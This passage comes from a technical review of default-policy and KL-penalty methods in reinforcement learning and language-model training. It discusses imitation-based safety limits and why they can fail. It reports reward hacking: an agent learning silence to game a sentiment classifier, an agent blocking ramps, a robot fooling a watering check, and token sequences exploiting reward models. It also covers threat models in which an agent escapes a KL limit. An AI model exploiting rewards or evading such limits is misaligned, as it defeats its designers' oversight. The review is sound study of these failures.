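An earlier version, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, varied the weight on the default's complexity in four tasks. With a low weight, the default almost always chose correctly but was very complex. A high weight made it nearly uniform, so the agent had to override it constantly. The sum of the two lengths was lowest when they had equal weight. This is mainly a check that training worked, because training with equal weights minimises that sum.

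In one simulation, the agent learned to walk to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and one goal came up more often. The complete model reached both goals. When the experimenters removed the agent policy and let the default policy act alone, it ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent goal. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region associated with deliberate control, make similar mistakes, often heading for familiar places.

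The model also reproduces the Stroop effect. Piray and Daw explained the effect with a default that favours reading. Here the default acquires that preference through practice, learning to respond to the printed word and ignore both the ink colour and the instruction. The divergence is highest when the model has to name the ink colour of a conflicting word. Its responses are also slowest then, because its output takes longer to reach the response threshold. If the model can choose between blocks of trials, it prefers those with fewer conflicts, as people do.

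Practice can also change which behaviour counts as control. In one experiment, people learned arbitrary colour names for shapes. At first, the colour of a shape interfered with naming the shape. After long training, it was mostly the shape that interfered with naming the colour. The model showed the same reversal after 44,000 trials. Similarly, the longer the model trained with a reward for one action, the more slowly it gave up that action when the reward no longer depended on it. In both cases, behaviour that began as a departure from the default became part of it. The penalty for a task therefore shrinks as the agent practises it, and so limits the agent less.

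Other results depend on the settings. In a task that psychologists use to separate planning from habit, Moskovitz and colleagues needed what they call "carefully-chosen parameterizations" to get an agent policy that planned and a default policy that acted from habit. Most settings produced mixtures of the two, and either pattern could appear in either policy. They point out that experiments with people and animals often find mixtures too. But a model that can produce so many patterns makes weaker predictions.

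The comparisons with human and animal data are almost all qualitative, and the model does not cover the delays people show when switching tasks. Any default policy that learns frequent behaviour would also produce many of the results. The complexity penalty matters most where the default policy ignores a cue it receives. In another test, the model trained separately on colour naming and word reading, and was then tested on words whose meaning conflicted with their colour, which it had not seen before. It answered most of them correctly and did better than a version without the penalty.

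MDL-C differs from policy compression in what it limits. Wu and Sims penalise policy complexity, while MDL-C penalises the default policy's description length and adds a second policy that can exceed that limit. Its designers see simplicity as an aid to generalisation, not as a consequence of limited mental resources.

### Compressing what the agent observes

Another approach accepts that a default can infer the task from the past, and penalises the agent only for information that the past does not predict. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, train an agent, RPC, with three parts. An encoder turns each observation s into an internal representation z, a policy chooses the action from z, and a predictor guesses the next z from the current one and the action. At each step, the agent incurs a penalty proportional to

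log φ(zₜ|sₜ) − log m(zₜ|zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where φ is the encoder's distribution and m is the predictor's. The predictor has the role of a default for representations. InfoBot used a fixed normal distribution in that role, so its agent incurred the penalty again whenever it sent the same information. RPC's agent incurs it only for what the predictor did not expect. The coefficient of the penalty adjusts during training to keep the agent within an information budget.

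The agent can meet the budget by making its representations easier to predict or by seeking out predictable situations. In a driving simulation, agents with smaller budgets overtook fewer cars. When they had to stay in one lane, they stayed further behind the car in front. They used more information when another car was within 15 metres, and they avoided such situations by staying more than 30 metres back.

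RPC earned more reward than earlier methods for the same amount of information. On a simulated two-legged walker with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, it scored 3,562. A method that compressed observations with a recurrent network scored 1,978, and methods that compressed each observation separately scored about 530. The recurrent network could in principle have learned the same strategy as RPC, so part of the gap is probably because recurrent networks are hard to train.

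Agents that used less information were also more robust to missing observations, a heavier robot and more slippery ground. In another test, where an adversary disturbed a simulated ant, agents that used 3 bits or more per observation ended up on their backs, while those that used less stayed upright.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that if an agent uses C nats per episode, it would lose at most

R_max · √(C/2)

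in expected return by acting without any further observations and relying on the predictor, where R_max is the highest possible return. At C = 0.02, the loss is at most 10% of R_max. At 2 nats, the formula permits the loss of everything, and an agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation reaches 2 nats after about ten observations. The experiments with missing observations are therefore better evidence of robustness than the bound.

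The main drawback is that agents with small budgets often get less reward on the tasks they train on, which Eysenbach and colleagues consider probably unavoidable. The penalty could also hinder exploration, because the situations an agent could learn the most from may be the hardest to predict.

RPC limits how much an agent reacts to new information, but it does little to limit how complicated the agent's behaviour is, because it does not penalise the predictor's complexity. An agent that has memorised the thousand-move maze needs one bit to learn which side its goal is on. If the predictor has also learned the route, nothing after that bit adds to the penalty.

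### Compressible sequences of actions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) favour simple sequences of actions. Their first agent, SPAC, has a default policy that predicts each action from the agent's recent actions. This default resembles one that Galashov and colleagues tested, but uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The agent does best if its actions form a pattern that the transformer can learn. It may even benefit from actions that signal what it will do next.

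The second agent, LZ-SAC, replaces the learned default with LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program. LZ4 shortens data by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier copies. At each step, the agent receives a penalty for the length its new action adds to the compressed record of its recent actions, and a bonus for randomness.

Saanum and colleagues compared LZ-SAC and SPAC on eight simulated robot tasks with two baselines: soft actor-critic, whose default is uniform, and Leibfried and Grau-Moya's agent, whose default is fitted. LZ-SAC learned faster than both baselines in most tasks, often reached higher final returns, and at worst matched soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic still did worse than LZ-SAC when its bonus for randomness was reduced. SPAC did best in two tasks, but its return was only about 75% of LZ-SAC's in the tasks with hopping, running and walking robots.

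SPAC's behaviour was visibly simpler. It held some joints still for whole episodes and switched others back and forth between two extremes, and its walker pushed itself along mostly with its left leg. With randomness switched off, SPAC earned the most reward per bit of information in five of the eight tasks, and LZ-SAC in the other three. LZ-SAC was usually more efficient when randomness was left on. It also earned the highest return at every level of observation noise, but noise reduced that return to 28% of its original level, close to soft actor-critic's 30%, so its robustness came partly from its higher starting point.

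One experiment tested how much of a task a default can learn from actions alone. The agent chose the first 15 actions of an episode, and the default then chose the rest without observing anything. SPAC's transformer could continue the task from this short sample. It generally did best, and in the running tasks it earned far more reward than defaults without memory. Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough sequence model could also learn to predict complex behaviour, and suggest penalising the description length of its weights, as MDL-C does.

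LZ4 retains nothing from one episode to the next, so a complicated sequence incurs the same penalty in the thousandth episode as in the first. Within an episode, the agent incurs the full penalty for an intricate routine only once, and repeating it adds little. LZ4 also detects only one kind of simplicity, which is repetition. In the rooms with two doors, it would compress a strict alternation of left and right very well, but it would compress almost nothing if the correct door depended on the number of prime factors, although that rule also has a short description.

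## When the default policy is a learned imitation of trusted behaviour

The default policies described so far either have a fixed form or learn from the agent. A designer concerned with safety may instead want a default that behaves like people they trust. No one can write down a person's action probabilities, so the designer has to train a model on records of what those people did and penalise the agent for departing from the model. The earlier limits on rare events then apply to what the model rarely does, and the model can still give a noticeable probability to an action that the people would never take.

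### Close to the imitator but not to the person

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show the problem with two actions. Suppose a trusted person never takes action B, an imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

KL(person ‖ imitator) = −ln 0.99 = 0.01 and KL(agent ‖ imitator) = 0

KL(agent ‖ person) = ∞

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two points close to a third are close to each other. KL divergence does not.

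Imitation training raises the probability of the recorded actions, so it reduces only the divergence from the person to the imitator. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that this divergence shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This result is enough to show that the default speeds up learning, because the earlier limit on what a penalty can prevent depends on divergence in the same direction. A small divergence in this direction does not limit what else the agent can do.

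For problems with finitely many states, the paper gives the imitator's probabilities explicitly:

π₀(a|s) = (times the person took a in s + 1) / (visits to s + number of actions)

If the person took A on all 998 visits to a state with two actions, the imitator gives B a probability of 1/1000, and always taking B there adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. A thousand times as much data raises this to 13.8 nats. In a state the person never visited, the imitator gives B a probability of one half, so always taking B adds only 0.69 nats.

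### Why more data does not close the gap

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns a much more capable, Bayesian imitator. It averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how the person chooses actions, weighting each by its prior plausibility and how well it predicts the record. In the theorem, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that can make such predictions, and each additional bit of program length halves the prior weight. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

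Let E be an event that has never happened but is easy to describe. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program in the mixture and build a second one. It makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts that the person will follow a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits, which describe E, the reward function, a target level of reward and a search for a policy that reaches it. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
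3. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of data has changed the ratio of their weights.
4. Adding up over all programs, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on the reward-seeking policy when E happens.

The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ · ln 2 nats. The paper gives the bound as Δ/ln 2, which is also true but about twice as large. The same reasoning gave the limit of ln(1/p) for a default that averages over tasks, except that here the mixture contains a "task" that nobody demonstrated.

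If Δ is 100 bits, the agent needs at most 69 nats to follow the reward-seeking policy for the rest of its lifetime, however long that is. Cohen and colleagues argue that the fixed part of Δ is small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But they give no figure for a real system, so the theorem does not establish how small a budget would have to be.

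The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only by reducing the supply of simple events that have not yet occurred, and that supply hardly shrinks. For example, reaching the billionth step is unprecedented but has a very short description, and there is always another such milestone ahead. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent with a lifetime budget can copy the imitator without penalty until one of these events occurs, then switch to another policy. Cohen and colleagues note a practical parallel in self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

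The theorem is a concern only if obtaining near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, because the reward differs from what the designers want. For example, a capable agent might take control of the process that delivers its reward. If the reward function were faultless, easy access to high-reward policies would be an advantage.

They also found that limiting total variation distance instead is worse, even when the default is the trusted person's exact policy. Under such a limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise expected reward. With a limit of 0.1, an agent facing one decision can move nearly 10% of its probability to the highest-reward action even if the person would never take it. A finite limit on KL divergence rules that action out. But a Bayesian imitator hardly ever gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so a KL limit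 rarely rules actions out when the default is such an imitator.

### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, generated the student's lines and served as the teacher's default policy. A separate sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

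They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as is usual in language-model training, but could not find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A coefficient large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. The one-in-a-million event discussed earlier has a similarly sharp threshold.

The agent therefore had a KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the agent's network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's own probabilities with Mixtral's so that the KL divergence matched that amount. The budget rose from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training.

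With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, many of them fit into one episode. The agent used most of its budget on the first few turns. After that, the transcript already showed both speakers saying nothing, so Mixtral predicted more silence and the agent could continue at almost no further penalty. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which used budget only once and made room for more rewards. The agents with 10 nats used nearly all of their budget on the same strategy but could not produce silence reliably.

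Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent named first, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

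Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore cover only agents that optimised successfully.

They then doubled the episode length without changing the budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation, and they advise developers to consider the total divergence.

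The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, and the agent could switch to it with only a small KL penalty, as the proof would suggest. But the theorem relies on behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also used Mixtral, which is not an explicit Bayesian imitator.

The agents' KL divergence from real teachers is also uncertain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, an agent that was always silent would be more than 10 nats from real teachers, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. If the agent were silent in only half of its episodes, such teachers would have to be rarer than about one in two billion for the divergence to exceed 10 nats.

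### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already described an imitator that avoids the problem in theory. It too keeps a weighted set of models of the person, but uses only the leading ones. A model qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of itself and all models with higher weights. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any qualifying model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

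Suppose two models qualify. One gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If either model had given B a probability of zero, the imitator would never choose B itself.

If w is the prior weight of the true model, that model stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − c/w. While it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. The log ratio of the agent's probabilities to the imitator's is then at least as large as the log ratio to the person's, so

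KL(agent ‖ person) ≤ KL(agent ‖ imitator)

A budget of 10 nats relative to this imitator therefore keeps the agent within 10 nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The agent must be allowed to decline to act, because there may be no policy that always acts and stays close to such a cautious default. In the extreme case, the qualifying models disagree so much that, for every action, at least one of them gives it zero probability.

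Requests for help become rarer over time. The 2021 paper proves that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, even over an infinite lifetime. It illustrates this with an imitator that learns to recommend restaurants for a travel agency. The agency's employee picks four features of a restaurant at random, with probabilities suited to each of three clients, and a client quits if the choices become clearly wrong. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. On average over 20 runs, it asked for help with 487 of roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit. The theorem is of little use at this scale, because its bound on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight.

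Cohen and colleagues acknowledge two demanding assumptions. One of the models must be exactly right, which is unrealistic when modelling a human being, and the designer must set c well below that model's weight, which is unknown. The method also requires far too much computation for realistic sets of models. In the 2024 paper, they suggest that a collection of neural networks might approximate the leading set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant hypothesis. They have no experiments with a cautious default.

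Even a perfect version would restrict useful behaviour. Readers of a LessWrong post about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan stops working when someone wants an AI to do something people could not do. One of them argued that people can judge results such as a cure for malaria even when the steps towards them look nothing like human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this. They expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but not the best a machine could achieve.

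### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

A Bayesian imitator leaves too many possibilities open in new situations, whereas neural networks trained on demonstrations can be too certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this with simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their default policies were normal distributions over continuous actions, whose mean and variance a network computed from the state. Far from the demonstrations, the variance collapsed towards zero, even though the network had no information there about what the expert would do.

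As in path-integral control, the same departure from the default adds more divergence when the variance is smaller. If the agent and the default have the same variance and their means differ by 0.5, the divergence is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The agent is thus penalised most for departing from the default in the states where the default is a poor guess. The training gradients grow in the same way and can make learning unstable.

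Rudner and colleagues took a default policy whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best performance and changed only its variance. As they lowered the variance, the penalties and gradients grew and returns got worse. When the variance was below 0.001, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

Their remedy is to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become more uncertain further from the data. The agent then follows the expert where there are demonstrations and explores elsewhere. They tested this on a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, using several defaults with the same mean actions but different variances. The mean actions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from the Gaussian process, the agent reached nearly 100%. With variances from neural networks, including averages of several networks, it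 never exceeded about 20%. Those networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so preventing the variance from collapsing completely was not enough.

With the Gaussian process, one demonstration worked as well as 15 on a simulated running robot. The computation is manageable for small datasets but grows quickly with more data. At 15,000 data points, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

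This remedy makes a default more useful for learning but weakens it as a limit. If the Gaussian process gives a variance of 1 in an unfamiliar state, an agent with a variance of 0.01 and a mean 0.5 away from the default's diverges from it by only 1.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues warn about this freedom in new situations. An overconfident network restricts the agent there, but to arbitrary actions instead of trusted ones. The agent can avoid both errors by asking for help, if someone is available to answer.

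### Reference models in language-model training

In language-model training, the default policy is usually called the reference model. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. Recipes published since then vary more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) finds that most papers keep a KL term, but several prominent ones replace the reference model during training or, like DAPO, drop the term.

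*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, keeps the KL penalty and regularly replaces the reference model. *Scaling Up RL*, from Nvidia, also keeps the penalty and replaces the reference model when test scores fall or stop improving. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, sets the penalty coefficient to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics questions, uses no reference model because two models would not fit in the memory of its two graphics processors.

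| Recipe | Penalty coefficient | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Replaced by the latest policy every 400 steps |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Replaced when scores fall or stall |
| *DeepTool* | 0 | No influence on training |
| *Aryabhata 2* | No penalty | None |

Training recipes without the KL penalty, like trust-region methods, still limit the size of each update but not how far the final policy can move from the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training may erase other abilities when the objective has no KL term, because the objective then does not refer to the original model.

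DeepSeek's schedule also leaves the original reference with little influence. The company trained a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400. By the rule of Ackermann and colleagues, if each period reached its own optimum, training would end at the same optimum as with a single fixed reference and a coefficient of about 0.00004. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

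Even with the penalty, training the final model for longer on rewards from a learned model of human preferences led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

The evidence for keeping or resetting the reference is mostly about scores and stability. In *Scaling Up RL*, scores fell towards the end of the first run and improved again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. But the reset also restarted the optimiser, and later resets coincided with new data and changes to the reward. Nvidia suggests that dropping the penalty suits models that have not had supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own model could already reason coherently.

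Ackermann and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They kept the reference fixed and divided the coefficient by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third and so on, which in theory gives the same optimum in each round as resetting the reference. This worked better than a fixed coefficient but not as well as resetting.

In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL penalty made training collapse when rewards came only at the end of an episode. That experiment trained models from scratch and used a recent copy of the agent as the reference, so it shows that a KL term can stabilise learning, but not that staying close to an original model helps. *iGRPO* (2026) keeps a reference model and raises a mathematics model's average score from 75.4 to 78.2, but the comparison does not isolate the penalty's contribution.

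These coefficients are also very small if the aim is to limit behaviour. With rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier bound of 1/α would allow 1,000 nats per answer at α = 0.001 and 10,000 at α = 0.0001, whereas 10 or 20 nats were enough for the silent teacher. These bounds are rough because the methods rescale their rewards.

A common way of computing the penalty weakens it further. *DeepSeek-R1*, *Scaling Up RL* and *iGRPO* all estimate the divergence from each sample as

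ρ − ln ρ − 1

where ρ is the reference's probability for the sample divided by the agent's. On average, this gives the correct KL divergence. But training follows the gradient of the estimate, and *iGRPO* shows that the penalty then changes the sample's log-probability with a weight of α · (ρ − 1). If the reference makes the sample nearly impossible, ρ is close to zero and the weight is close to −α, whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

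Averaged over fresh samples from the agent, the gradient of this estimate is the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which mainly penalises the agent for no longer doing what the default does. For the event with a one-in-a-million chance under the default, a reward of 1 and α = 0.1, the true KL penalty keeps the event's probability under the agent at 2%. With the gradient of the estimate, that probability settles at about 90% once the agent has discovered the event.

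## What the divergence does not measure: outcomes, rare extreme rewards and the scale of reward

The divergence measures only how unlikely the agent's choices are under the default policy, not their consequences, even if that policy exactly reproduces a trusted person's behaviour. A divergence of a few nats can completely change the outcome of an episode, while changes in behaviour that add hundreds of nats can have no effect on it.

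### Small changes with large effects

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and at one of them the agent can start a machine without a safety check. The trusted person skips the check 1% of the time, and so does the default. An agent that always skips it has a trajectory KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, an average of 0.0046 nats per step. Suppose the agent also chooses between two equally good wordings at every step, and the default picks each half the time. Choosing one of them 60% of the time adds 20 nats over the episode, and always choosing it adds 693. Even the 60% preference, which is harmless, therefore adds over four times as much divergence as always skipping the safety check.

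Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, and that very small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. Mutti, Del Col and Restelli (2022) note in *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* that different action probabilities can also lead to nearly the same states and actions. They therefore compare policies by the resulting states and actions.

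By the data-processing inequality, a limit on the trajectory KL also limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move from the default's, but a low average KL per step is a much weaker limit. Suppose a controller gives 1,000 doses of insulin per episode, and the default's doses vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the agent lowers every dose by 0.1 units, each dose adds 0.005 nats, which makes the trajectory KL 5 nats. The total falls by 100 units, or 3.2 times its standard deviation, and the default gives a total that low in fewer than one episode in 1,000.

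### Penalising unusual states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The true reward measured the patient's health, but the agent trained on a proxy reward that put more weight on the price of insulin. The agent gave slightly less insulin than the default, and the patient's glucose level moved far outside the healthy range.

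They propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Suppose skipping the safety check at the first step leaves the machine overheated for the rest of the episode. The agent then spends almost all its time in a state where the default policy spends 1% of its time. Ignoring discounting, the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures is about 4.6 nats, a thousand times the average divergence per action. The penalty works only if the state includes the machine's temperature.

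They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio of the agent's occupancy to the default's, minus 1:

χ² = E_μ [ μ(s,a) / μ₀(s,a) ] − 1

Here μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the agent and the default, and the average is over the agent's states and actions. For the overheated machine, χ² is about 99.

With this divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee about the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the default visits. If we measure each gain over the default in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the default,

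true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1−r²) · χ² ) )

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy gain is at most 1, and a gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A proxy gain of 0.6 guarantees only that the true reward does not fall. The paper also proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give this kind of guarantee in general. To use the guarantee, a designer has to estimate r, which requires some information about the true reward.

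They tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles, and the unpenalised agent blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could drive faster. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. The chatbot's proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one supplied the "true" reward. In the tomato-watering grid world, the robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

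| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
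| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst behaviour. In the glucose task, penalties on action probabilities did not improve on the default, while penalties on occupancy closed most of the gap between the default and an agent trained on the true reward. The choice of divergence mattered little in the glucose task but a lot in the tomato world. For a chatbot, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent, and the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between runs.

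Occupancy is harder to penalise because there is no simple formula for it. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to distinguish the states the agent visits from those the default policy visits, and computed the penalty from its output. They also chose the coefficients that gave the highest true reward, which a designer usually cannot measure.

### Rare, extreme rewards

A KL penalty can fail even on outcomes if the reward occasionally takes enormous values. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as the sum of the true utility and an error, and consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

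Take a Pareto distribution, in which the default's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻² for any t above 1. The average reward is 2, and the reward exceeds one million once in a trillion episodes. Suppose the agent raises that probability to one in a thousand and otherwise copies the default. Rewards above one million average two million, so this adds about 2,000 to the expected reward. The divergence is only

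0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats

The agent does even better with a more extreme target. Giving a probability of one in 100,000 to rewards above a billion raises the expected reward by 20,000 with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an expected reward as high as we like and, at the same time, a divergence as close to zero as we like.

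No penalty coefficient can then prevent such behaviour. The sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite, so there is no best policy. The gain in return has no limit, so the bound on divergence in terms of that gain is useless. The limits on rare events still hold, so the agent cannot make the extreme outcomes common at 0.02 nats. But if the extreme rewards are errors, the agent gets an enormous reward while its true utility stays about the same as the default's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

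A fixed KL budget may make matters worse. Kwa and colleagues describe an agent that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. When the budget is used up, the agent can still gain reward by making the exploits more extreme. To stay within the budget, it may lower the quality of its ordinary answers, which contribute little to its reward by then.

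Training does not necessarily produce policies with low divergence and extreme rewards, since these are only one family of high-scoring policies. It might instead find policies that are further from the default and have higher true utility.

With light-tailed rewards, a small divergence allows only a small gain. For example, if the default policy's reward exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average reward from 1 to at most 1.21. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true utility is unbounded and the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of it, the average true utility grows without limit as the penalty coefficient shrinks towards zero.

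Independence between error and utility is a strong assumption. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies widely for middling answers and not at all for very good or very bad ones. Selecting for very high rewards then picks out middling answers with large positive errors.

Bounding the reward rules out heavy tails but can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If the designer caps its reward, the agent has no reason to account for huge gains and losses.

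### Evidence on reward models

To see whether real reward models give heavy-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models. One of the two, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, they could not search every sequence, and light-tailed rewards do not guarantee light-tailed errors.

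More recent results are less reassuring. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a language model to exploit a newer reward model with token sequences that did not have to make sense as text. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The target reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the default, but the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This was a deliberate attack on a reward model that was not given the prompt, so it shows that such exploits exist but does not measure how often they arise in ordinary training.

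### Other ways to measure divergence

Zhang and colleagues recommend Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large probability ratios. The Rényi divergence of order k, for k above 1, is

D_k(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(k−1) · log E_π [ (π/π₀)^(k−1) ]

As k approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At k = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as k grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. The table compares several measures for the Pareto example and for the harmless 60% preference in wording over 1,000 steps.

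| Measure | Extreme rewards one time in a thousand | Mild preference in wording |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 20 |
| Reversed KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π) | 0.001 | 20 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0003 | 0.69 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 13.8 | 39 |
| Log of the largest ratio | 20.7 | 182 |
| χ² divergence | 1,000,000 | about 10¹⁷ |

Rényi and chi-squared penalties are sensitive to extreme rewards that barely affect the KL divergence, but they also penalise a harmless change more. None of these measures depends on whether a change is harmful.

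The reversed KL divergence restricts rare new behaviour even less than the usual one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their average, cannot exceed ln 2. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes an experiment in which using the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the same rewards as the usual KL divergence and more varied answers. That variety is a good reason to use it, but its low maximum makes it a poor limit on rare behaviour.

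A different divergence also changes the form of the best policy. Under a KL penalty, an outcome's probability grows exponentially with its reward. For a Rényi budget, Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy is usually

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(k−1))

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and t is a threshold set by the budget. The agent never gives answers with rewards below t, and above t their probabilities grow only as a power of the reward. At order 2, this is the kind of reweighting used in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), which replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared one when a model learns from a fixed set of preferences.

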